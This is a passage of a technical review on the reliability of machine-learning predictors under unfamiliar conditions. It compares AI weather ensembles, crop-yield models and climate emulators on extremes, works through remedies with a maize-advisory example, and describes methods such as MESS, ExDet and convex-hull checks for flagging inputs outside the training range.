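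Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles at increasing distances beyond the local records of 1979–2021. They measured distance in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes and used a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the IFS by 18 to 34 per cent at the old record and by 55 to 62 per cent two standard deviations beyond it.

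The growing advantage is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 observed values in 2022 were that far beyond a heat record. The IFS had predicted such values about eight times too often, so the AI ensembles scored better mainly by assigning them a low probability on days when they did not occur. For the 28 values that did occur, WeatherNext 2's error, measured over the full range of its forecast, was 18 per cent larger than the IFS's.

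The results for cold are more convincing. On the 203 values at the same distance beyond the cold records, WeatherNext 2 had a tail error of 0.38 °C, about half the IFS's 0.74 °C. For wind, the ensemble ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the IFS at every distance and lead time, while GenCast-mini, a reduced version of a larger model, always did worse than the IFS. A service that forecasts storms therefore cannot rely on results for temperature.

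### Strong cyclones and experience from elsewhere

A record-breaking local extreme does not show that a model trained on global data had to extrapolate, because the training data may include similar conditions elsewhere. An afternoon of 40 °C, for example, would be extraordinary in London but not in Seville.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI model FourCastNet could forecast strong cyclones after they were removed from its training data. One version was trained on the full data, another without any cyclones of category 3 or above, and others without such cyclones in a single ocean basin. All versions predicted ordinary weather about equally well. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast those of category 5, the highest category. The versions that lacked them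 in only one basin still had some skill there, so training on strong storms in other basins had helped.

Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case in Dubai, where GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because storms with similar dynamics had occurred in other regions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three newer AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and reports that the two in operational use outperformed the physics-based ensemble, with a larger advantage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Those two models had strong cyclones in their training data, so this result does not contradict Sun and colleagues.

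The practical lesson for advisory systems is to look in other places for conditions missing from the training data. A maize archive from a single district may lack hot, dry summers that are common a few hundred kilometres away.

### Maize in the 2012 drought

The 2012 drought reduced US maize yields by about 13 per cent. Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, trained predictors on county yields in the Corn Belt from 1980 to 2011 and tested them on 2012. The inputs were past yields and 16 weather variables. Two of these variables, air dryness and evaporative demand on crops, reached more extreme values in 2012 than in the training years.

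They report two measures of accuracy. The root mean square error (RMSE) gives the typical error in bushels per acre. R² compares the squared error with the differences in yield between counties:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the county yields)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than predicting that year's average yield for every county. Lasso is a linear regression that drops weak inputs. VITA is a transformer, a type of neural network, that first learned weather patterns from a separate dataset.

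| Predictor | R², 2012 | RMSE, 2012 | R², 2013 | RMSE, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.14 | 37.9 | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.22 | 36.1 | – | – |
| Lasso | 0.41 | 31.4 | 0.40 | 23.9 |
| VITA | 0.56 | 27.1 | 0.58 | 20.0 |
| Lasso trained on part of the 2012 data | 0.79 | 19.0 | – | – |

Lasso's typical error was 31 per cent larger in the 2012 drought than in 2013, a normal year (about 2.0 t/ha instead of 1.5), but its R² was almost the same. Rearranging the formula for R² gives a standard deviation of county yields of about 41 bushels per acre in 2012 and 31 in 2013. The larger errors of 2012 therefore made up about the same share of a larger variance. A farmer who must decide whether the yield will fall below a threshold needs to know the size of the error, which R² does not show.

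VITA was the best predictor in both years, but the drought affected it about as much as it affected Lasso. Its error was 36 per cent larger in 2012, the drought year, than in 2013, a normal year. It beat Lasso by 14 per cent in 2012 and 16 per cent in 2013, so its lead did not come from handling extreme conditions especially well. Its first stage of training also included the 2012 weather, though not the yields.

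The tree-based predictors did worse than Lasso, as one would expect of methods that predict a constant beyond their last split. But the least accurate predictor was also linear. Extreme Lasso, a linear regression that gives large errors extra weight, had an R² of 0.045. The errors of the tree-based predictors also had a large systematic part. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around it, and the squared average error made up 26 per cent of the total for the forest, 22 per cent for the boosted trees and 1 per cent for Lasso.

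The direction of this systematic error is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues define error as observed minus predicted yield, so the forest's average error of +19.3 bushels per acre would mean its predictions were too low on average. That is surprising for a drought beyond anything in its training data. The forest may have matched 2012 with earlier droughts, when yields were lower partly because farmers had older varieties, or the sign may have been reversed in the calculation. Anyone correcting the forest for this bias would first need to check the individual predictions.

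The last row of the table suggests how much the other predictors lost by having no outcomes from the drought, but it probably exaggerates the loss. Gupta and colleagues trained the predictor in that row on 80 per cent of the 2012 data and tested it on the rest. Many test counties may therefore have had neighbours in the training data.

Even a few outcomes from the new conditions helped, in line with the theory of transfer. Gupta and colleagues added between 5 and 30 randomly chosen counties from 2012 to Lasso's training data and gave them extra weight. Predictions were best with 20 counties and improved as the weight rose. Twenty counties chosen at random worked better than 20 spread evenly from humid to dry. An agency would not know in advance that 20 was the best number, because finding it required the outcomes of the other counties.

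These predictors used weather up to 6 November, when most of the harvest was over, so no one could have used them to advise farmers before sowing. A system that relied on a seasonal forecast would have made larger errors.

### Crops in unfamiliar regions

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data* (Chakravarty, 2025) tested two neural networks across seven farming regions of the United States, training them on one region and predicting the 2022 yields of another. The relative error, introduced in the previous section, is the resulting error divided by that of a network trained on the test region itself. The table shows some results for maize with GNN-RNN, a network that combines several years of weather with information from neighbouring counties.

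| Trained on | Tested on | RMSE, bushels per acre | RMSE when trained on the test region | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Uplands | Northern Crescent | 22.3 | 24.4 | 0.91 |
| Mississippi Portal | Heartland | 23.5 | 22.7 | 1.04 |
| Heartland | Prairie Gateway | 56.2 | 42.9 | 1.31 |
| Heartland | Southern Seaboard | 49.7 | 25.1 | 1.98 |
| Eastern Uplands | Prairie Gateway | 97.4 | 42.9 | 2.27 |

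Moving a network to a new region barely raised its error in some cases and more than doubled it in others. Even the network trained in Prairie Gateway, a semi-arid region on the southern plains, had difficulty predicting yields there. Chakravarty attributes this partly to irrigation, which was not among the inputs. Because irrigation affects yield, a record of which fields are irrigated might help more than further weather data.

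The second network, MMST-ViT, also used satellite images. When Chakravarty trained both networks on three regions and tested them on a fourth, the error of MMST-ViT often rose by a smaller percentage than that of GNN-RNN. In the hardest test for maize, its error was 15 per cent larger than that of a version trained on the test region, compared with 48 per cent for GNN-RNN. The percentage was smaller because MMST-ViT had been less accurate to begin with, and its error was still larger, at 50.3 bushels per acre against 32.1 for GNN-RNN.

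### A ceiling on predicted floods

Hydrologists often predict river flow with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information about past weather forward from day to day. In the standard design, an engineer can find out how large a flood the network could ever predict without waiting for one. Each of its internal signals hⱼ lies between −1 and 1, and the predicted flow is a weighted sum of them:

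ŷ = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ < b + Σ |wⱼ|

Training fixes b and the weights wⱼ, so the right-hand side is a ceiling on the prediction, however much rain falls. The engineer can convert it to cubic metres per second and compare it with the flood that the local dykes are meant to withstand. If the ceiling is lower, the system can never warn of that flood. A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a warning, because the network's predictions may level off well below it.

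### Climate emulators trained only on the past

Many climate emulators learn from simulations that already include future emissions scenarios, so a test on such a scenario may contain little that differs from their training data. Agana Navarro and colleagues therefore trained three emulators only on simulations of 1850–2014. They tested the emulators on 2015–2023 and on two simulated futures up to 2100, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions. Their baseline was a random selection of data from 1850–2014 that they had kept out of training.

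| Change in error from the baseline | Temperature: U-Net and ConvLSTM | Temperature: ClimaX | Rainfall: all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | −1% to −4% | +3% to +5% | +0.4% to +5% |
| Low emissions, to 2100 | −2% to −4% | +4% to +5% | +2% to +5% |
| Very high emissions, to 2100 | −3% to −5% | +6% to +8% | +4% to +8% |

Rainfall predictions worsened in every test, most of all under very high emissions. Agana Navarro and colleagues suggest that temperature is easier to predict because it follows greenhouse gas concentrations closely, while rainfall depends on local processes with thresholds. A system that passes a test on temperature may therefore fail on rainfall.

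The emulators' errors were already between 0.8 and 1.1 on the baseline, while the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3, so the small percentage increases don't show that these emulators were robust. An emulator whose error doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 would show a 100% increase and still be twice as accurate as these. ClimaX had the largest percentage increases but also the smallest errors in every test, so an agency that had to use one of the three should choose it.

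### Where learned models held up

Predictors that were more accurate in ordinary conditions were usually more accurate in extreme ones too. VITA led in both the drought and the normal year, and ClimaX led in every simulated future. Weather forecasting had exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast and FuXi lost their lead over HRES on record-breaking events. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that two AI ensembles predicted wind two days ahead less accurately than the IFS overall, but predicted record winds better. An operator can therefore use ordinary accuracy to choose which predictors to test, but not to decide which to rely on in extreme weather.

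Errors were generally larger in extreme conditions, even for the predictor that remained the most accurate. VITA was more accurate than Lasso in 2012, but that would not have helped a farmer who expected the accuracy of a normal year. An agency should therefore base its safety margins on errors measured in extreme cases.

Learned models performed best when conditions were new to one place but had occurred elsewhere in the training data, as with cyclones in another ocean. They performed poorly when the training data lacked a whole class of events or the inputs omitted an important factor, such as irrigation. Few tests went far beyond everything in the training data. Even in weather forecasting, which has huge samples, the most extreme heat test used only 28 values, some probably from the same heatwave. A maize season 3 °C hotter than any recorded locally would be a more severe test than almost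 all of these, unless the training data included fields from a hotter region.

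## Improving the predictor for conditions not yet seen

A season of 35 °C is new to the district in the maize advisory but probably ordinary somewhere else. Records from such places are the first thing to look for, because they contain real outcomes and already exist. If there are none, an engineer can redesign the inputs, add simulated seasons, bring in a process-based model or choose a predictor that behaves better outside its training range. Weighting past cases by their density ratio can supplement these remedies but not replace them, because it adds no cases where the archive has none.

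### Borrowing cases from warmer places

Borrowing data from warmer places relies on the assumption that the local field, once it is equally warm, will respond as fields there do today. The tests on real extremes gave this assumption mixed support, since data from elsewhere helped with strong cyclones but not always with maize.

Places differ in more than climate. Soils hold different amounts of water, and midsummer days are shorter nearer the equator, which affects when some varieties flower. Farmers also sow on different dates and may irrigate. Avalanche services have a similar problem if they use winter records from a lower, warmer mountain range, because its slopes differ in shape and ground cover.

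Suppose a hotter district has records of seasons from 30 to 37 °C. Its farmers irrigate, so yields there fall by only 0.4 t/ha per degree above 30 °C and are still 6.0 t/ha at 35 °C. A k-NN predictor that uses these records would predict 6.0 t/ha for the local field at 35 °C, where the true yield is 4.0 t/ha, and would recommend the wrong variety.

The engineer might try to correct for the difference using temperatures that both districts have recorded. Between 30 and 32 °C, the irrigated yields average 0.4 t/ha higher. Subtracting this gives 5.6 t/ha, which is still above the advice threshold of 5. The correction assumes a constant gap between the districts, but plotting the gap against temperature would show that it grows from zero at 30 °C to 0.8 t/ha at 32 °C. It would be safer to borrow data only from fields without irrigation.

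Adaptation causes a less visible error. The advisory must predict how the ordinary variety yields at 35 °C, but farmers in a hot district may have stopped growing it long ago. Their records show yields after decades of adjustment, so predictions based on them will probably be too high for the first very hot seasons elsewhere. No place has records from a carbon dioxide concentration that the world has not yet reached. Some local outcomes from the new conditions are therefore valuable even when data from other places are plentiful. Outcomes from 20 counties were enough to improve predictions for the 2012 drought.

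### Searching a library of simulated climates

An analogue forecast can also draw on simulations, which contain far more years than any observed record. Ding, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs*, searched existing runs of four climate models, each 700 to 4,000 years long. They compared the observed state of the ocean with every simulated state from the same calendar month, using the distance

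d² = Σ (x/σ_obs − y/σ_model)²

Here x is an observed departure from normal and y is the simulated one, and the sum covers sea surface temperature and sea surface height at every grid point. Dividing each value by the standard deviation of its source gives the two variables equal weight. Ding and colleagues then took the 15 closest states from each model, looked up how the simulation had continued from each one, and averaged the 60 continuations.

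For forecasts up to a year ahead, this matching method was about as accurate as running the climate models forward from observed conditions, and it was more accurate in the eastern equatorial Pacific. Matching on surface temperature alone made the forecasts substantially worse.

Analogues work in the tropical Pacific because a few large patterns explain most of its variability. In general, with d independent covariates, halving the distance to the nearest case requires 2^d times as many cases, which is about 1,000 times as many for d = 10 and a billion times as many for d = 30. *AI-Informed Model Analogs for Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction* (Landsberg, Barnes and Newman, 2025) cites an estimate that matching the air flow over the whole Northern Hemisphere to within observational error would require more than 10³⁰ years of data.

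Landsberg and colleagues reduce the problem by learning where on the map a close match matters. Their network multiplies two weather maps by the same grid of weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the difference between the weighted maps predicts how much the later outcomes will differ. In three forecasting tasks, analogues chosen with these weights beat analogues matched over the whole globe or only over the target region, on both simulated and observed weather. The gains can be small. For summer temperatures in southern California three to four weeks ahead, the method made just over 4 per cent fewer classification errors than climatology. An advisory service could learn the weights in its own k-NN distance in the same way.

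Neither library was built to represent a warmer world, since Ding and colleagues used runs with fixed greenhouse gas concentrations and Landsberg and colleagues subtracted the warming trend before matching. Both supply more examples of natural variability, such as rare El Niño events, but none of a warmer average climate. To find analogues for a warmer climate, an engineer would need runs with rising greenhouse gas concentrations and should express simulated and observed values as departures from their respective averages over the same fixed historical period. This keeps the warming in the data while removing the climate model's average bias, provided the bias does not change as the climate warms.

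### Making new inputs resemble old ones

Sometimes a condition is new only because of the variable used to describe it. At sea level, air at 30 °C can hold at most about 26 g of water vapour per kilogram, while air at 34 °C and 80 per cent relative humidity contains 27 g. An archive with no temperatures above 30 °C would therefore have no case with that specific humidity (the mass of vapour per kilogram of air), but probably many with a relative humidity of 80 per cent. If the outcome depends on how close the air is to saturation, using relative humidity makes those cases useful for predictions at 34 °C.

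*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on a component of climate models. These models divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 km wide, too wide to show individual storms. Neural networks can estimate how storms, radiation and turbulence heat and moisten the air in each column. Such networks have worked in climates 1–2 °C warmer than their training climate, but made large errors when the climate was 4 °C warmer.

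Beucler and colleagues changed three inputs:

- They replaced specific humidity with relative humidity.
- They replaced temperature with buoyancy, the upward force on air rising from near the surface. This depends on the difference between the rising air and its surroundings.
- They divided the heat carried upwards by evaporation by a measure of how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

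They then trained networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet with surface temperatures 4 °C below a present-day reference, and tested them at 4 °C above it. A further test used a cold planet with continents. The table gives the mean squared error in W² m⁻⁴.

| Tested on | Linear regression, original inputs | Network, original inputs | Network, changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cold ocean planet | 288 | 172 | 169 |
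| The ocean planet 8 °C warmer | 759 | 2,167 | 422 |
| A cold planet with continents | 242 | 1,098 | 297 |

A network trained in the warm climate had an error of about 362. The relative error was therefore 6.0 with the original inputs and 1.2 with the changed ones. Accuracy in the cold climate did not indicate this difference. With the original inputs, further training of the network in the cold climate worsened its predictions for the warm one. Linear regression was less accurate than the network in the cold climate but much more accurate in the warm climate.

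The method did less well over land. On the planet with continents, changing the inputs cut the error after 8 °C of warming from 709 to 292, a smaller percentage reduction than on the ocean planet. Evaporation over land also depends on soil and plants, so the third change is less effective there. When networks trained on the planet with continents were used on the ocean planet at the same temperature, changing the inputs raised the error from 247 to 312. Beucler and colleagues compared the networks' outputs with stored simulations and did not run the networks inside a climate model, where errors could build up from one time step to the next.

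They also propose a procedure for finding such inputs. The engineer first checks whether the distribution of the new variable is similar in both climates. One measure of the difference between two densities p and q is the Hellinger distance,

H = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The engineer then tests the variable in a cheap model, such as linear regression, and finally in the intended predictor. It is best to start with the input that shifts most. In early experiments, changing temperature alone seemed to do harm, but it helped once relative humidity had replaced specific humidity.

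### When an anomaly misleads

The most common transformation is the anomaly, the departure from a recent average. If the average moves with the climate, anomalies stay in their old range almost by construction, but this does not make them a good input.

The average temperature in the maize archive is 29 °C, so its hottest season, at 32 °C, has an anomaly of +3 °C. Suppose the climate warms until the recent average is 32 °C. A season of 35 °C then also has an anomaly of +3 °C, and k-NN predicts 6.72 t/ha from the same five seasons as before. The prediction is no better, but the distance to the nearest past case has fallen from 3 °C to zero, so the season no longer looks unfamiliar. If the average rises to 33 °C, the same season has an anomaly of +2 °C and the prediction rises to 7.20 t/ha. The true yield is still 4.0 t/ha, because the crop responds to the temperature itself and not to its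 difference from an average.

A moving baseline is valid when whatever is at risk adapts as fast as the baseline moves. This may be roughly true of people who get used to heat, or of a city that enlarges its drains as rainfall increases. For maize, breeders would have to raise the crop's heat tolerance by a degree for every degree of warming. Schlenker and Roberts found the same temperature threshold in both halves of their record, which is evidence against such adaptation. In avalanche forecasting, snow still melts at 0 °C however mild the average winter becomes.

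Beucler and colleagues avoided this problem because their new inputs combine several variables and discard a difference that matters little to the outcome. If temperature is the only input, any transformation that gives a season at 35 °C the same value as an old season makes the predictor predict the same yield for both. Before using an anomaly, the engineer should therefore ask an agronomist or another expert whether two cases with the same anomaly would have the same outcome.

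### Training on simulated futures

If neither real records nor better inputs cover the new conditions, simulations can supply both inputs and outcomes. The best test of this remedy comes from downscaling, which turns the coarse output of a global climate model into local detail. Regional climate models do this with physical equations but take a lot of computing time, so many groups train faster predictors to reproduce their output.

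Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026), in *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, compared 40 versions of such predictors from 13 institutions, including boosted trees, simple neural networks and image-generating models. Each received daily maps of temperature, humidity, wind and pressure-level height at a resolution of about 200 km, and predicted the day's maximum temperature and rainfall at about 10 km. The regional model's own output served as the truth. Every predictor was trained in two ways:

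- on simulated weather from 1961–1980 alone
- on the same years together with 2080–2099 under a high-emission scenario

The test period was 2041–2060. Rampal and colleagues withheld its outcomes from the participants, so nobody could adjust a predictor to fit them. They then compared the predicted changes since 1981–2000 with those in the regional model.

| Change by 2041–2060 | Hottest day of the year | Wettest day of the year |
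|---|---|---|
| Regional model, Alps | +2.27 °C | +7.5% |
| Regional model, southern Africa | +2.74 °C | +18.2% |
| Regional model, New Zealand | +2.26 °C | +18.5% |
| Most predictors trained on 1961–1980 | +1.5 to +2.0 °C | +2% to +8% |
| Most predictors trained on both periods | Within 0.1–0.3 °C of the regional model | About 5 percentage points higher than with 1961–1980 alone, but usually still too low |

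Adding future years to the training data largely solved the problem for heat but not for heavy rain. Rampal and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall in heavy rain partly to the small number of extreme rain events in the training data. Even for temperature, one predictor trained with future years still predicted only 1.43 °C of warming for New Zealand.

The second form of training used 40 years of data instead of 20, which could explain some of the improvement. If the amount of data were the main reason, though, the predictors trained on 20 years should also have done worse on the historical test period, but most did about as well. Exposure to a warmer climate is therefore the more likely cause.

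Historical tests were also a poor guide to which predictor would do best in the future climate. Some predictors trained only on 1961–1980 ranked high for temperature in the historical test and low in the future one, or the reverse. Training on both periods mostly removed these large changes in rank. A team that can train only on the past should therefore choose its predictor with a test that requires extrapolation.

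The results probably overstate how well the remedy works in practice. The test years lie between the two training periods, so the second group of predictors only had to interpolate. All training and test data for a region also came from one global model, and the inputs were a coarsened version of the regional model's own output. A service would apply its predictor to the output of other global models, which have different biases. The benchmark includes tests on unseen global models, but Rampal and colleagues leave those results to a later study. They cite earlier work in which predictors that did well with the global model used in training did much worse with another.

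Training on several global models may reduce this dependence. *EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) uses three global models, each paired with two or three regional models. The predictor receives a label for the regional model it should imitate but none for the global model that supplied the input, so it can also run on global models that were not in its training data. It first corrects large-scale differences, then adds local detail. Removing the model labels mainly affected the first step, which suggests that the models differ more in large-scale weather than in how that weather produces local detail.

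For the maize advisory, the engineer could add simulated seasons from the process-based crop model, in which yield falls by 0.7 t/ha per degree instead of 0.8. With one simulated season every 0.2 °C from 32.2 to 38 °C, k-NN predicts 4.5 t/ha for 35 °C and recommends the right variety. The remaining error of 0.5 t/ha comes from the crop model, so more simulated seasons would not reduce it. If the crop model left out a collapse in yield above 34 °C, the predictor would miss it too.

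### Combining a learned predictor with a process-based model

A team that has a process-based model can instead use it for every prediction and train a second predictor on its errors:

prediction = process-based model + learned correction

In the maize example, the crop model predicts 4.5 t/ha at 35 °C. Its predictions for the five hottest past seasons were on average 0.16 t/ha too high, so a k-NN correction lowers the prediction to 4.34 t/ha. The corrected prediction's error is 0.34 t/ha, compared with 0.5 t/ha for the crop model alone and 2.72 t/ha for k-NN alone.

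The prediction improves because the error bound for nearest neighbours is proportional to the steepest slope of the curve being predicted. The yield falls by 0.8 t/ha per degree, but the crop model's error changes by only 0.1 t/ha per degree, so the bound is eight times smaller when k-NN predicts that error instead of the yield. If the crop model had the right slope but started the decline one degree too late, its error would be constant above 31 °C and k-NN would remove it completely.

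The method requires the process-based crop model's errors to change slowly as conditions become unfamiliar. A mechanism missing from the model breaks this assumption. If the crop failed completely above 34 °C, for example, the combined prediction would still be 4.34 t/ha. The correction can also be misleading if the engineer tuned the model on the same seasons used to calculate its errors, because those errors will look smaller than the errors in new seasons. The engineer should calculate the errors on seasons not used for tuning.

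The process-based model's output can also be used as an input to the learned predictor, but whether this helps depends on the predictor. The crop model's 4.5 t/ha for the new season is lower than anything it calculates for past seasons, so k-NN again uses the five hottest seasons and predicts 6.72 t/ha. A straight line from simulated to actual yields fits all 31 seasons exactly and predicts the correct 4.0 t/ha, because the crop model already contains the bend at 30 °C that a straight line in temperature could not fit.

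Building physical laws into a network is a weaker way to combine physics with learning. Beucler and colleagues report that networks forced to obey conservation laws almost exactly still made large errors in a warmer climate. These laws rule out impossible predictions, but a prediction can obey them and still be wrong.

### Regressors built to extrapolate

Some predictors include an explicit assumption about what happens beyond the data. Local linear regression, which gave the correct yield in the maize example, assumes that the slope at the edge continues.

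A more cautious method gives a range. As Engelke and colleagues describe, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that a chosen derivative of the curve stays within the limits observed in the data, even outside the data's range. The slope in the maize archive lies between −0.8 and 0 t/ha per degree, so under this assumption the yield at 35 °C must lie between 4.0 and 6.4 t/ha. That range does not settle which variety to plant.

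#### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen (2024) developed a method called engression, which extracts information about unseen inputs from the scatter of past outcomes. Most regressions assume that chance variation is added to the outcome, so that y = f(x) + ε. Engression assumes that it is added to the input:

y = f(x + ε)

Suppose the temperature in the field can differ from the recorded temperature by up to 1 °C in either direction. Some seasons recorded at 32 °C were then 33 °C in the field and yielded only 5.6 t/ha. Because yields fall steadily with heat in this range, the lowest yields recorded at 32 °C reveal the curve up to 33 °C. To learn about 35 °C in this way, the field and recorded temperatures would have to differ by 3 °C.

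The method gives misleading predictions if the scatter has another cause. Low yields at 32 °C caused by pests or poor soil contain no information about yields at 33 °C. An engineer can check the assumption where the curve is flat. If chance affects only the temperature, and by no more than 1 °C, every season recorded below 29 °C should yield exactly 8 t/ha. If yields vary as much at 27 °C as at 31 °C, engression is the wrong method. The proof that engression can recover the curve outside the data covers only a single covariate.

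#### Methods from extreme value theory

Two kinds of method use extreme value theory for prediction, and the first deals with extreme inputs. In the progression method of Buriticá and Engelke (2024), the engineer converts inputs and outcomes to a common scale based on how rare each value is. A temperature reached once in 31 seasons lies at about 2.7 on this scale, and one reached once in 1,000 seasons at about 6.2. For many kinds of data, the converted median outcome follows a nearly straight line at large inputs, so the engineer can fit the line, extend it and convert the result back.

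Extrapolating along a straight line requires the tails to be regular enough for the line to hold, and the error is controlled only for inputs up to a limit that depends on the number of past cases. The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the archive. If only the distribution of inputs changes (covariate shift), the curve remains valid, but warming can quickly take inputs beyond the limit that a short archive supports.

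Extreme quantile regression deals instead with outcomes that are extreme for a given input, such as the river flow that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded under today's conditions. The engineer first estimates a less extreme level q₀, which is exceeded with probability p₀, and then extends it to a smaller probability p:

q = q₀ + σ · ((p₀/p)^γ − 1) / γ

The scale σ and the shape γ describe the tail beyond q₀, and a forest or neural network can learn how they depend on the covariates. If q₀ is 200 m³/s, p₀ is 0.1 and σ is 50 m³/s, the formula for p = 0.001 gives 492 m³/s with γ = 0.1 and 697 m³/s with γ = 0.3. Since γ is hard to estimate from few extremes, a flood agency should calculate the result for several plausible values.

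These methods can predict outcomes more extreme than any in the record, but they do not necessarily extrapolate to inputs outside it. If a forest estimates σ and γ, both stay constant beyond its last split. The predicted flow can exceed every recorded flow, but it will not keep increasing as rainfall moves beyond the record. Extreme quantile regression therefore suits rare outcomes under familiar conditions, while unfamiliar conditions still require one of the other remedies.

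### Matching the remedy to the data and knowledge available

| What the team has | Remedy | What must be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes from places that already have the new conditions | Borrow cases | Soil, day length, variety and management are similar or among the inputs | Irrigation or long adaptation makes local yields look too high |
| Long climate simulations and a problem with few important variables | Model analogues | The library includes warming, and the climate model's bias stays constant | No close match, or a library with no warmer climate |
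| Physical knowledge of what determines the outcome | Change the inputs | Equal values of the new input lead to equal outcomes in both climates | An anomaly hides a fixed threshold, such as the melting point |
| A credible simulator of future inputs and outcomes | Train on simulated futures | The simulator includes the mechanisms that matter | The predictor copies the simulator's errors or depends on one climate model |
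| A process-based model and past outcomes | Learn the model's error | The error changes slowly beyond the data | A mechanism missing from the model takes effect |
| Expert reasons to expect a trend to continue | Local linear regression | The slope at the edge of the data continues | A new threshold, or too few cases to estimate the slope |
| One covariate, and scatter that comes from variation in it | Engression | Chance variation affects the input, not the outcome | Scatter from pests or soil looks like information about heat |
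| Many past cases with regular tails | Progression | The straight line on the common scale continues | The new input lies beyond the limit that the archive supports |
| Familiar inputs but a need to plan for rare outcomes | Extreme quantile regression | The tail follows the assumed family of curves | A wrong shape parameter, or inputs outside the record |
| None of these | Use the fallback outside the training range | The fallback does not depend on the same missing cases | Climatology from the old climate also misleads |

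## Recognising an unfamiliar input at the time of use

When the maize advisory receives a temperature of 35 °C, nobody knows the yield yet, so a check on the prediction can use only the new input and the archive. Most predictors do not include such a check, so the engineer has to add a step that compares each new input with those in the archive and flags it if it differs too much.

### Checking one variable at a time

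The simplest check flags an input if any covariate lies outside its past range:

x < min or x > max

Checking whether each covariate is within its recorded range catches the 35 °C season but misses new combinations such as the hot, dry July. It also raises many false alarms when there are many covariates. In a stable climate, a new season has a 2/32, or about 6 per cent, chance of being hotter or cooler than all 31 on file. With ten independent covariates, the check would flag 1 − (30/32)¹⁰, or about 48 per cent, of ordinary seasons.

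Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score, the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS). For each covariate, let f be the percentage of past values below the new value x. The covariate's score is then

- 100 · (x − min) / (max − min) if x is below every past value
- 2f if f is at most 50
- 2 · (100 − f) if f is above 50
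- 100 · (max − x) / (max − min) if x is above every past value

MESS is the lowest of these scores. A typical value scores close to 100, a rare one scores close to zero, and one outside the range scores below zero. In the maize archive, 29 °C scores 97 and 32 °C scores 6. A temperature of 35 °C scores −50 because it exceeds the highest temperature in the archive by half the width of the range.

Elith and colleagues developed the score while predicting how far the cane toad, an invasive species, could spread in Australia. Their models' predictions mostly agreed for the present climate but differed widely for a climate several degrees warmer, and MESS maps showed where the models had to extrapolate. The software also maps which variable causes the low score, so a forecaster can see whether the problem is heat or rainfall.

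MESS still treats each covariate separately, and Elith and colleagues warn that it does not detect changes in the correlations between them. It can also miss a gap in the archive. If half the archived seasons were cooler than 28 °C and half were warmer than 30 °C, 29 °C would get the highest possible score despite having no close match.

### Familiar values in new combinations

*Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) addresses the problem of unfamiliar combinations of inputs with a tool called ExDet, short for extrapolation detection. ExDet calculates two numbers, named NT1 and NT2 in the manual for *r.exdet*, a version of the tool for the free mapping software GRASS.

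NT1 resembles MESS but adds up the distances outside the range instead of taking only the largest. Suppose a day lies outside the past range on five covariates, by 10 per cent of the range on each. MESS gives it −10, the same as a day that is outside by 10 per cent on only one covariate, while NT1 gives it −50 on the same scale.

NT2 applies to inputs that lie within every single range. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the archive's average while allowing for the correlations between covariates:

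D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m contains the averages of the covariates and S their variances and covariances. For two covariates t and r, both measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (t² − 2ρtr + r²) / (1 − ρ²)

If July temperature and rainfall have a correlation of 0.8, a July that is 1.5 standard deviations hotter and wetter than average has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 2.5 from the average. A July that is equally hot but 1.5 standard deviations drier than average has a D² of 22.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

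NT2 divides D² by the largest D² in the archive, so a score above 1 means the combination is new. If that largest value is 9, the hot, wet July scores 0.28 and the hot, dry one scores 2.5. ExDet also identifies the covariate whose removal would reduce the distance most.

Dividing by the largest past value makes NT2 sensitive to outliers. With one freak July at D² = 25 in the archive, the hot, dry July would score 0.9 and pass. The Mahalanobis distance also treats the archive as a single cloud around its average. If an archive contains only cold, wet winters and hot, dry summers, a mild day halfway between them gets a low score even though no past day resembles it.

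### The convex hull

The convex hull of the archive is the smallest region without dents that contains every past case. With two covariates, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. An input x lies inside if some weighted average of the past cases xᵢ reproduces it exactly:

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can determine whether such weights exist. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses this test to separate interpolation from extrapolation. The hull follows the shape of the archive more closely than a separate range for each variable does. If all past Julys lie in a band from cool and dry to hot and wet, a hot, dry July is outside the hull, even if its temperature and rainfall are each within their past ranges.

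The hull is the range when there is one covariate, but with several it can contain large empty areas, and a single outlier can stretch it a long way. The test also doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is, so a season 0.1 °C beyond the record fails in the same way as one 5 °C beyond it. If there are more covariates than past cases, almost every new input falls outside the hull and the test becomes useless.

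### The dissimilarity index

The distance to the nearest past case detects both new combinations and gaps, because it is large wherever no past case is close. It is also closely related to the error bound for nearest neighbours. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, turned this distance into a score in four steps:

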